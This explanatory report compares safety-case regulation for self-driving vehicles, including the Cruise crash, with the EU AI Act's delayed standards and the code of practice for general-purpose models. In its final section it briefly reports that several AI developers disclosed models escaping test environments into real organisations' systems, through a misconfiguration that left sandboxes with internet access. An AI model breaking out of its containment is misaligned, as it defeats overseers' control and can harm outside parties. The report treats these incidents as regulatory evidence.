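ONR can rewrite its own principles in a few months, but vehicle rules can take much longer. Vehicle makers sell the same model in many countries, so governments negotiate many of the rules jointly, and the first UN rules for fully automated driving took about ten years. Those rules require a safety case for the approval of systems that use machine learning to recognise pedestrians and other traffic. Governments already plan to amend them.

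An automated driving system is the hardware and software that handles all steering, braking and monitoring of the road under set conditions. These conditions, called the operational design domain, might be one city's streets in daylight without snow. The manufacturer has to show that the system is safe under these conditions and detects when they no longer hold.

### Adopted in June 2026 but not yet in force

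On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, held two votes on global rules for self-driving cars because its members belong to two different treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote and approved the rules unanimously. Thirteen countries, including the US, Canada and China, voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement.

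Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object to the new regulation, provisionally numbered 185. More than a fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, would have to object to block it. The regulation will therefore not be in force at the end of 2026 but probably will be by early February 2027.

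The 1998 agreement does not provide for mutual recognition, and each country decides how much of the text to put into its own law. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the US will almost certainly not adopt the text, but the text might influence what US regulators accept as credible evidence. China is writing more detailed national rules based on the draft, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

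The guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft when the forum voted. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a plan for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The group responsible will first meet in December 2026. Its agenda includes the safety-case provisions and "end-to-end" systems, in which a single trained network turns sensor data into driving commands.

### What the manufacturer has to show

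According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft's central principle is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer has to support this with a safety case.

Suppose a manufacturer claims in its safety case that its vehicle gives way to cyclists at junctions after dark. The evidence might include a thousand simulated junctions, fifty runs on a test track and several months on public roads. Simulation can cover situations too rare or dangerous to stage, but the manufacturer has to show that the results can be trusted. If the simulated cyclists all have bright lights, the thousand simulations provide little evidence of how the vehicle would respond to a cyclist without lights. Sidley notes that the authority can ask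 for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, with procedures and responsibilities for finding and correcting dangers from early design until the vehicle leaves service. Internal and external auditors check the system periodically. Once vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety problems, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to update its analysis. The vehicle must store data that investigators can retrieve.

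The rules set few numerical thresholds. The vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision", for example, but no figure defines how well a competent and careful driver performs. A proposed change to the draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would clarify that the manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies that level of performance. An authority may therefore have to judge whether the manufacturer's chosen level is suitable, as well as whether the vehicle meets it.

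### UL 4600 and the ISO standards

UL 4600 is a US standard for the safety cases of products that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced that the standard now covers trucks as well as cars. The standard requires a safety argument that addresses subjects such as risk analysis, testing, data, software tools, maintenance and the people who interact with the vehicle. It also lists prompts to help developers avoid overlooking hazards.

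A developer must keep a hazard log but can use any reasonable method to fill it. Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that companies can choose their own sensors, computers and logic, but have no flexibility in "how you describe that it's safe".

UL states that the standard does not set an acceptable level of risk or pass/fail criteria for safety. Suppose one company accepts a death every 10 million hours of driving and another accepts one every million hours. Both could write complete, well-organised safety cases, but a regulator would still have to decide whether either risk was acceptable. The scope text in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for even a well-formed and complete case.

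Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can supply parts of the argument in a safety case. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken circuit that freezes the camera image. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault, such as when low sun dazzles a working camera and the software misses a pedestrian. A vehicle developed using only ISO 26262 can still have hazards of this second kind.

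ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of the whole automated driving system. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, 2026) describes it as adding risk criteria, validation measures and monitoring after release. "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO can publish while a subject is still developing and before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

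### Approval before sale in Europe

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already imposes much of what the UN rules require. The original version, which the European Commission has since amended, covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a set route or in a car park. A national approval authority, or a testing body acting for it, assesses the system before the vehicle goes on sale.

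Some of its requirements are numerical. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

*v*/(2*b*) + *r* + *t*/2

where *v* is the difference in speed, *b* the braking rate, *r* the time taken to start braking and *t* the time taken to reach full braking. For a vehicle with seated, belted passengers, the values are 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

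No formula can cover every situation, so the manufacturer also has to identify other dangerous scenarios and set its own criteria for the risk that remains. The regulation suggests 1 death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion, based on European accident data, but manufacturers can justify a different measure. A risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service.

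Road testing alone could hardly establish such a low rate. Showing it with 99% confidence, using the method for reactor protection software, would take about 46 million hours of driving without a death. There were 8,000 robotaxis in China and the US in 2025, according to the Korea Herald. Driving 12 hours a day, they would need nearly 16 months to reach that total. They do not all run the same system, and manufacturers would probably update the software several times in that period.

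The authority therefore relies heavily on the manufacturer's argument. It uses spot checks and tests to verify that the argument meets the requirements and that the manufacturer does what its documents describe. If the authority is satisfied, the remaining risk is considered acceptable under the regulation for the vehicle to enter service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety. If not, the authority can refuse approval. The EU's general law on vehicle approval lets national authorities order corrections or recalls if a vehicle later proves dangerous. Member states can still regulate where and how automated vehicles operate.

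Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether to authorise automated vehicles and can later suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The secretary must also publish a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

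### The US programme that never started

US vehicle makers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves a model before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). Covington's *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025) explains that applicants would have submitted a safety case and an independent assessment of their technology and safety management system. NHTSA would have decided whom to admit, and participants would have reported every quarter and after certain events.

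In return, participants could have received exemptions from federal vehicle standards, some of which assume that a vehicle has a driver. A company that NHTSA turned away would not have received these exemptions but could still have sold vehicles that met the standards.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal in late June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency had hoped to oversee a substantial share of automated driving but expected few companies to join. The carmakers' trade association had said the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. Commenters also raised concerns about the independent assessors. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be mandatory. The exemptions became less valuable as a reward because NHTSA was also simplifying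 its other exemption processes and had begun to propose changes to the standards.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would ban the sale of an automated vehicle unless its manufacturer had developed a safety case, but it would not require the case to be approved. According to The Trucker, the manufacturer would have to submit the case to the transport secretary only "upon request". Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that regulators would not routinely see the cases. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June that the House committee responsible for vehicle design had left major automated-vehicle provisions out of the broader vehicle bill it passed.

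| Route | Who judges the safety case | Measure of safety | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | National approval authority | Set tests, plus criteria the manufacturer justifies | Refuse approval; order corrections or recalls |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | British transport secretary | Careful and competent human driver | Refuse, suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| AV STEP (withdrawn) | NHTSA, using an independent assessment | Terms of the programme | Refuse entry |
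| SELF DRIVE Act (bill) | The manufacturer, unless the secretary asks for the case | No unreasonable risk | Sales banned if there is no safety case |

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath.

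Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the collision, and published their reports in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

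The reports examine the crash and Cruise's dealings with regulators, not the wording of its safety case, so readers have to infer its assumptions from how the car behaved. Pulling over after a minor collision makes sense because a stationary car can cause another crash, but it is safe only if the car correctly identifies what it hit and nobody is underneath.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, in particular by not showing the department the video of the car dragging the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5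 million penalty for crash reports that left out the dragging.

ISO 26262 would probably not have prevented the crash, because Exponent's main findings concern misjudgements by the software rather than broken parts. ISO 21448 fits the problem better. An analyst using it might have asked what happens when the car misjudges a collision, but would first have had to consider that a person could be under the car. UL 4600's prompts and an independent assessor would have given the company more chances to think of that.

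The EU regulation requires a vehicle that has crashed to aim to stop and then to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stationary state that reduces the risk of a crash. It cannot resume normal driving until its own checks or an operator confirm that it is safe. However, the manoeuvre for reaching that condition involves stopping in the safest possible place, which a manufacturer could read as permission to pull over. The vehicle's own checks could also miss a person underneath. An approval authority might have caught the problem by testing with a dummy under the car, but the numerical tests in the 2022 text do not include this scenario.

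### Monitoring in place of settled standards

Monitoring lets a regulator approve a system before anyone knows every situation it will face. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer that departs from the listed test values must support its assumptions with monitoring data from vehicles in service. Manufacturers can also correct software across a whole fleet much faster than they can replace a mechanical part.

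But someone may be hurt before monitoring reveals a problem. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years. A fleet with the defect could therefore run for years without a serious injury.

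A company can find such defects earlier by monitoring less serious events that happen more often. The Cruise failure required two mistakes, misjudging a collision and losing track of a person. Either mistake can happen without hurting anyone, for example when a car misjudges a light bump from a shopping trolley. The company would have to record and investigate these events even though they caused no damage.

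US rules focus on crashes. Brooks (2026) told a House committee that regulators also need data on incidents such as disengagements, when the automated system stops driving, because this data could help prevent later harm. Representative Lori Trahan wanted more data on unexpected stops after some Waymo robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic during a San Francisco power cut that darkened traffic signals. NHTSA is preparing a rule on incident reporting, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).

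Monitoring also depends on companies reporting honestly. Cruise had video of the dragging from the start but left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. Investigators can find such omissions more easily if they can retrieve stored driving data, but the regulator has to ask for it.

Even complete and honest reporting works best when each accident does limited harm and the same fault shows up repeatedly. A road regulator can suspend a fleet after one serious crash, before the fault injures many people. Nuclear regulators can't rely on accident reports in the same way, because the accident that reveals an omission in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) may be a core meltdown.

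## The EU AI Act and the late standards for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on requirements that a company must meet before it sells a high-risk system, such as recruitment software. A regulator that waited for incident reports would miss most of the errors such software makes, because an applicant who is wrongly rejected may never learn that software made the choice. The Act leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are late. The standards bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements by 12 to 16 months.

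### How the Act uses standards

Under the Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The listed uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and identifying people by their faces. The products include lifts, toys and medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties and a code of practice.

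Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system itself, on subjects such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Article 40 gives the presumption of conformity to systems that meet a cited harmonised standard. The European Commission noted in its 2025 request for standards that a system meeting only part of a standard also gets the presumption for the requirements that part covers.

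The EU took this design from its product-safety rules. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts the design with the EU's earlier digital laws, such as its data protection regulation. A provider that doesn't use a standard can interpret the legal text with help from guides or legal opinions, which, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, may be available sooner and fit the product better.

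For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system and can sell it without outside approval. There is no equivalent of the peer review of a US reactor's PRA. The presumption of conformity helps the provider later, if a national authority investigates the system.

For some systems, a missing standard also changes who does the assessment. A provider of facial identification software can assess its own software only if it fully applies harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has authorised. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms a similar rule for products. For example, a toy maker might normally be able to certify its own toys by following harmonised toy standards. If a toy contains high-risk AI, the maker can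 do this only if it also applies AI standards, or the official substitute, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system.

### What a provider must decide about accuracy

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the system's instructions. Without a standard, the provider has to choose the metrics and decide what level is appropriate.

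Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable. A program that rejects everybody is right about 900 people, so its accuracy is 90%. Another program selects 80 suitable applicants and 120 unsuitable ones. It is right about 860 people, so its accuracy is only 86%, although it is far more useful. A careful provider would also report other measures, such as the share of suitable applicants the program finds (80%) and the share of its selections who are suitable (40%).

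The provider then has to define "suitable" and decide whether finding 80% of suitable applicants is enough. If it uses managers' past decisions as the correct answers, a program can score well by repeating the managers' mistakes. The provider must also choose which applicants to test on and whether to report results separately for women or older people.

A standard could settle several of these questions, for example by listing the measures to report and describing how to build a fair set of test cases. It could hardly set one pass mark for recruitment software, medical devices and lifts, so providers would still have to justify some choices. But a provider following a cited standard would know that its method was acceptable. Without one, it might sell its program to hundreds of employers before learning that an authority considers its measures misleading.

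### From the first request to the first standard

CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards bodies, set up a joint AI committee called JTC 21 in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The EU did not publish the Act until July 2024, so the committee spent the first year after the request working from a law that could still change.

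The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation on JTC 21's work for officials from the member states, reports that the Commission issued a new request in the second quarter of 2025, with a deadline of August 2026. The high-risk requirements were due to start applying that month. Even if the committee had met the deadline, companies would have had no time to use the standards, and the Commission would still have had to review them before citing any. The committee expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

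CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the two organisations' technical boards adopted in October 2025. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Drafts that did well in the public enquiry, the stage at which national members vote and anyone can comment, could skip the final vote. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

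EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to come out. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published on 30 July, called it the first harmonised standard for the Act, but compliance with it gave no presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it in October. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin of 2 December from the law firm Arthur Cox, says the presumption covers Article 17.

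EN 18286 appears to be the only standard cited for the Act at the end of 2026. A recruitment software company can follow it to organise its work, including testing and documentation procedures. The company cannot use it to show that its program is accurate enough, because accuracy falls under Article 15. The toy maker cannot use it to avoid an outside assessment either, because the standard does not cover the requirements for the system itself.

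iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) lists another standard written for the Act, on cybersecurity, as a draft in July 2026. *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that a Chinese regulator announced on 24 November that the EU had adopted an international data quality standard developed under Chinese leadership. The report does not mention a citation in the Official Journal.

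EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining standards may take. Its public enquiry was due to open a few weeks after the October 2025 meeting, so it took about eight months from the start of the enquiry to adoption and another three to citation. At the same pace, a draft that entered its enquiry in July 2026 would be cited around June 2027, leaving providers about six months to apply it before the first postponed requirements take effect. Skipping the final vote might bring the citation forward somewhat.

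### Causes of the delay and the small drafting group

The presentation to the Council of the EU attributes the delay to the technical difficulty of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. The committee's participants came from more than 20 countries and included large and small companies, researchers, consumer groups and other non-profit organisations.

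ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in European standardisation and takes part in the AI work, accepts that the subject is difficult but also blames the delay on an "inefficient management system", poor understanding of how to draft standards, and "obfuscation" about what they should contain. ANEC does not identify who was responsible for the obfuscation, so it is hard to tell whether anyone deliberately slowed the work or people disagreed about what the Act needed.

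The emergency measures raised the question of whether a text written by a few people can still represent a consensus. CEN-CENELEC defended the drafting group as exceptional and temporary. The group's drafts would go to the ordinary working groups for final comments and then to a public enquiry open to all national members and other interested parties, and the national members can still reject a draft.

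Skipping the final vote probably weakens consensus more. If a draft passes its enquiry and skips the vote, the committee deals with the comments only in the next edition. Suppose most national members approve a draft on accuracy, but a consumer group points out that providers could leave older applicants out of their tests. The committee could publish the draft without fixing this, the Commission might cite it, and a provider could then claim a presumption of conformity until a new edition appeared. The Commission can prevent this by refusing to cite the standard. Its staff also attend the working groups and advise on whether drafts meet the request, so they should hear of serious objections early.

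The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, investigated one about JTC 21's transparency and mix of experts. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to see that the standards bodies work more openly. By then the committee had finished EN 18286.

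### A moving start date or a fixed one

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have linked the start of the high-risk requirements to the availability of standards or other support. According to Niestadt (2026), in the European Parliament briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the requirements would apply to the listed uses six months after the Commission confirmed that enough support was available, and to AI in regulated products twelve months after. Without that confirmation, they would apply on fixed dates in 2027 and 2028.

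The Parliament and the member states' governments kept the long-stop dates but dropped the link between the rules' start date and the readiness of the standards. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date for the listed high-risk uses.

| Version | Listed uses, such as recruitment | Regulated products, such as lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
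| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Six months after confirmation, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Twelve months after confirmation, by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Law since July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The proposal would have given some committee members a reason to delay. If the Commission had confirmed the support on 1 February 2027, the requirements for recruitment software would have started on 1 August. Three more months of committee argument would have moved the start to 1 November. A company that wanted more time could have gained it by raising objections until early June 2027. After that, the long-stop date would have set the start date. The US rule for new reactors creates a similar conflict of interest.

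Consumer groups, by contrast, would have been under pressure to accept a weak text quickly, because each improvement they asked for might have postponed the protection they wanted. But a stalled committee could not have blocked the requirements altogether. The Commission could have counted other kinds of support, and the long-stop dates applied in any case.

Because the dates are fixed, a company that slows the committee only shortens its own time to prepare, and consumer groups can press for a better text without delaying the start date. The drawback is that the requirements will apply on 2 December 2027 even if most of the standards are still missing, and providers would then have to make all the decisions about accuracy themselves.

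These incentives also depend on whether companies believe the dates will hold. The EU has already moved them once because the standards were late, so committee members might expect another delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension. The EU's amending law directs the Commission to have the standards and other support ready in good time.

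Standards for AI in regulated products may be harder to keep on schedule. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards that would let a manufacturer satisfy the AI Act and the law covering its product together. These should build on the cited AI standards, but only EN 18286 has been cited so far. Work on the US shutdown standard similarly had to wait for the standard for reactors at power.

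### The dispute over postponement

Companies supported a delay but disagreed about its form. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, wanted the fixed dates that eventually became law. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the start date linked to the availability of standards and official guidance. Two telecoms associations asked for a full year after the standards were in place. Fixed dates let companies know when they must comply, but don't ensure that the standards and guidance will be ready by then.

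European Union lawmakers gave legal certainty and cost as reasons for the delay. They thought that applying the requirements without standards or guidance could lead countries to interpret them differently, and would add costs that outweighed the benefit of keeping the original date. Some governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, which might have compared these savings with the harm from delaying the Act's protections.

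ANEC opposed any postponement. It argued that standards are voluntary, so their absence is no reason to suspend a legal duty, and that companies are used to working under rules whose standards change over time. The risks to consumers already exist. ANEC also warned that a delay would suggest that technical committees can hold up EU law. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which Niestadt also cites, was also concerned about the delay.

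ANEC's argument is strong for recruitment software, because the provider can assess its own system with or without a standard. Without one, it would have more work and less certainty, but it could start. The argument is weaker for facial identification, because a provider without standards needs a notified body (an outside assessor), and the system for authorising these bodies was also behind schedule. Applying the Act on time might have kept some systems off the market because nobody was available to assess them. Lawmakers could have postponed the requirements only for systems that need an outside assessor, but they postponed them for all the listed uses.

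The postponement will also have effects after 2027. A high-risk system on the market before the start date is exempt from the requirements until its provider significantly changes the design. The Omnibus applies this exemption to every unit of the same type and model. A company that launches a recruitment program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting Article 15. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from the start. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Software companies update their products often, so many may lose the exemption fairly soon, but a company could also delay an improvement to keep it.

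The law allows the requirements to apply without standards, as ANEC argued they could, but sixteen months later than ANEC wanted.

### Common specifications and guidelines

Where standards are missing, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are technical rules that bring the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. Providers have less freedom to depart from these specifications than from a standard, because they must justify that their own solution is at least equivalent.

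The Commission can use this power if the standards bodies refuse its request, deliver late, or produce standards that depart from the request or inadequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject, and none expected within a reasonable time. The last condition is hard to meet when a committee is late but still working. The committee missed the April 2025 deadline, the Commission then extended it, and CEN and CENELEC promised the standards by the end of 2026. While that promise was credible, the Commission would have struggled to argue that it expected no standard within a reasonable time.

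The Commission does not appear to have adopted any common specifications for high-risk AI so far. EU lawmakers listed the late availability of common specifications among their reasons for the postponement. To draft them, the Commission would probably need many of the specialists already writing the standards, which could slow both.

The Commission has made more use of guidelines, which explain how it interprets the Act, but following them gives no presumption of conformity. On 19 May 2026 it published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* noted that they had been expected in February. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The AI counts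 as a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide, even if the maker describes it as a way to save energy.

These guidelines help the appliance maker determine whether the requirements apply, but not how to meet them. The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which would be more useful to a provider choosing accuracy measures. For AI in regulated products, guidelines on combining the Act with product law are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the requirements apply. Guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, which leaves a recruitment software company three months to use it before it must comply.

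## The EU code of practice for the most capable AI models

The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but not its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of new models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

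The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to harm public health, safety or society on a large scale, partly because many companies build products on them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires providers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. There is no harmonised standard for these duties, so most providers rely on a code of practice.

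### What following the code proves

Article 56 gives the job of organising such codes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. If no adequate code had been ready by August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

Article 55 lets a provider rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate means of complying.

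Adhering to the code does not give a provider the presumption of conformity that a standard would. The provider can offer its adherence as evidence, but the Commission can find that evidence insufficient without having to overturn a presumption. Law firms sometimes blur this difference. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* says that joining the code should bring a "presumption of compliance", while Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* correctly warns that following the code does not guarantee compliance.

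Departing from the code is not automatically illegal. If a signatory skipped an outside evaluation that the code calls for, the Commission would still have to show a breach of the AI Act itself before fining the company, because the code is voluntary. The company could argue that its own tests were adequate, but it would have lost its simplest way of showing that.

| Route | What it does for the provider | Available for these duties in December 2026? |
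|---|---|---|
| Cited harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | No |
| Code of practice | An accepted way to demonstrate compliance, with no presumption | Yes |
| Other adequate means | The provider has to justify its own approach | Yes |

Signing still has practical advantages. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than other providers, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission has announced stricter checks for companies that do not sign.

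### From a risk scenario to a Model Report

The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Each signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess and limit the risks of its models. The law firm BCLP notes that the signatory must review its framework at least once a year.

For each model, the provider then identifies the systemic risks. It must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. It turns each risk into scenarios, such as a criminal with little training using the model to break into a hospital's computer network.

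To analyse this scenario, the provider studies past attacks, tests the model's hacking ability and estimates how likely and how serious an attack would be. It also has to monitor the model after release. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German news report, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that data on how people use a model can be used in several steps of the risk assessment. Such data might show that criminals split an attack into harmless-looking requests, a tactic the provider's tests had not covered.

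The provider also sets the acceptance criteria, usually as a series of capability levels. For example, it might decide that the risk becomes unacceptable once the model can carry out a whole attack on a practice network without expert help. The code requires a safety margin because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities, so the provider might decide to act once the model can complete half the steps. It would then have to add safeguards or hold the model back. BCLP's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour and releasing the model in stages.

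The provider records the analysis and its decision in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. If it sends an interim report by then, it has up to 15 more working days to send the full one. It must update the report if something undermines the reasoning in it, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model. Providers are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exemption depends on who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on their expertise and independence. The AI Office discussed the plan with experts from 19 organisations in July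 2026. The office wants evaluators who are free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence, and some participants asked for clearer criteria on managerial and financial influence.

After a serious incident, the provider has to send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health.

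### How close this comes to a safety case

The Model Report has much of the content of a safety case. The provider must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins and report its test results. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. In the hospital example, the provider might argue that the model is acceptable because it cannot complete an attack, and add that this would no longer hold if somebody gave the model better hacking tools.

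Nobody has to approve the Model Report before the model goes on sale, whereas an automated vehicle in Europe needs approval first. The AI Office might first read the report on the day of release. The Office can act afterwards, so the arrangement is stricter than the scheme without penalties that Buhl and colleagues discuss.

The code's outside check is also narrower than the peer review of a US reactor's probabilistic risk assessment, which covers the assumptions too. Outside evaluators mainly test the model. They might confirm that it failed to break into the practice network without considering whether half an attack was a sensible threshold.

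METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for the framework, with headings for risk acceptance, the effectiveness of safeguards and outside assessors (METR, 2025). A template helps companies avoid omissions, but a company could fill in every section and still accept too much risk, as it could with UL 4600, the US standard for automated vehicles.

### Finding a breach of the "state of the art"

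The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that signatories will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out the systemic risk with a less advanced method. A separate measure requires state-of-the-art model evaluations. Its glossary defines best practice as what providers accept as working best at a given time, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. The AI Office therefore knows to look for the standard at the forefront of the field, but it has no list of approved tests.

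Suppose the provider in the hospital example tested its model's hacking ability only with an exam, and concluded from the model's poor score that the risk was low. The AI Office could look for research published before the release showing that models do much better when testers give them software tools and many attempts. It could also check whether other signatories were already testing this way, and run the stronger test itself. If the model then broke into the practice network, the provider could hardly claim that the exam had conclusively ruled out the risk.

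The provider would have some defenses. One research paper may not establish where the forefront was, and the AI Office would have to judge the provider by what the provider could have known at the time. The AI Office might also struggle to use competitors' Model Reports as evidence, because they contain trade secrets and the provider has a right to respond to the case against it. A failed prediction doesn't prove that the method was outdated, since good tests also miss things.

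Comparing companies with one another will not help if they all have the same weakness. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed incidents in which their models escaped from tests and got into real organisations' systems. Possibly none of the three was far behind the others in containing its models. The AI Office would do better to compare their practices with those of ordinary network security, where keeping dangerous tests off the internet is a long-standing precaution.

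The AI Office may not need to define the state of the art if a company has broken its own rules. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), a misconfiguration gave Anthropic's supposedly isolated test environments live internet access. If a provider has committed to isolation in its framework, the AI Office can compare that commitment with what happened. However, a provider can reduce the risk of such a breach by making weaker commitments.

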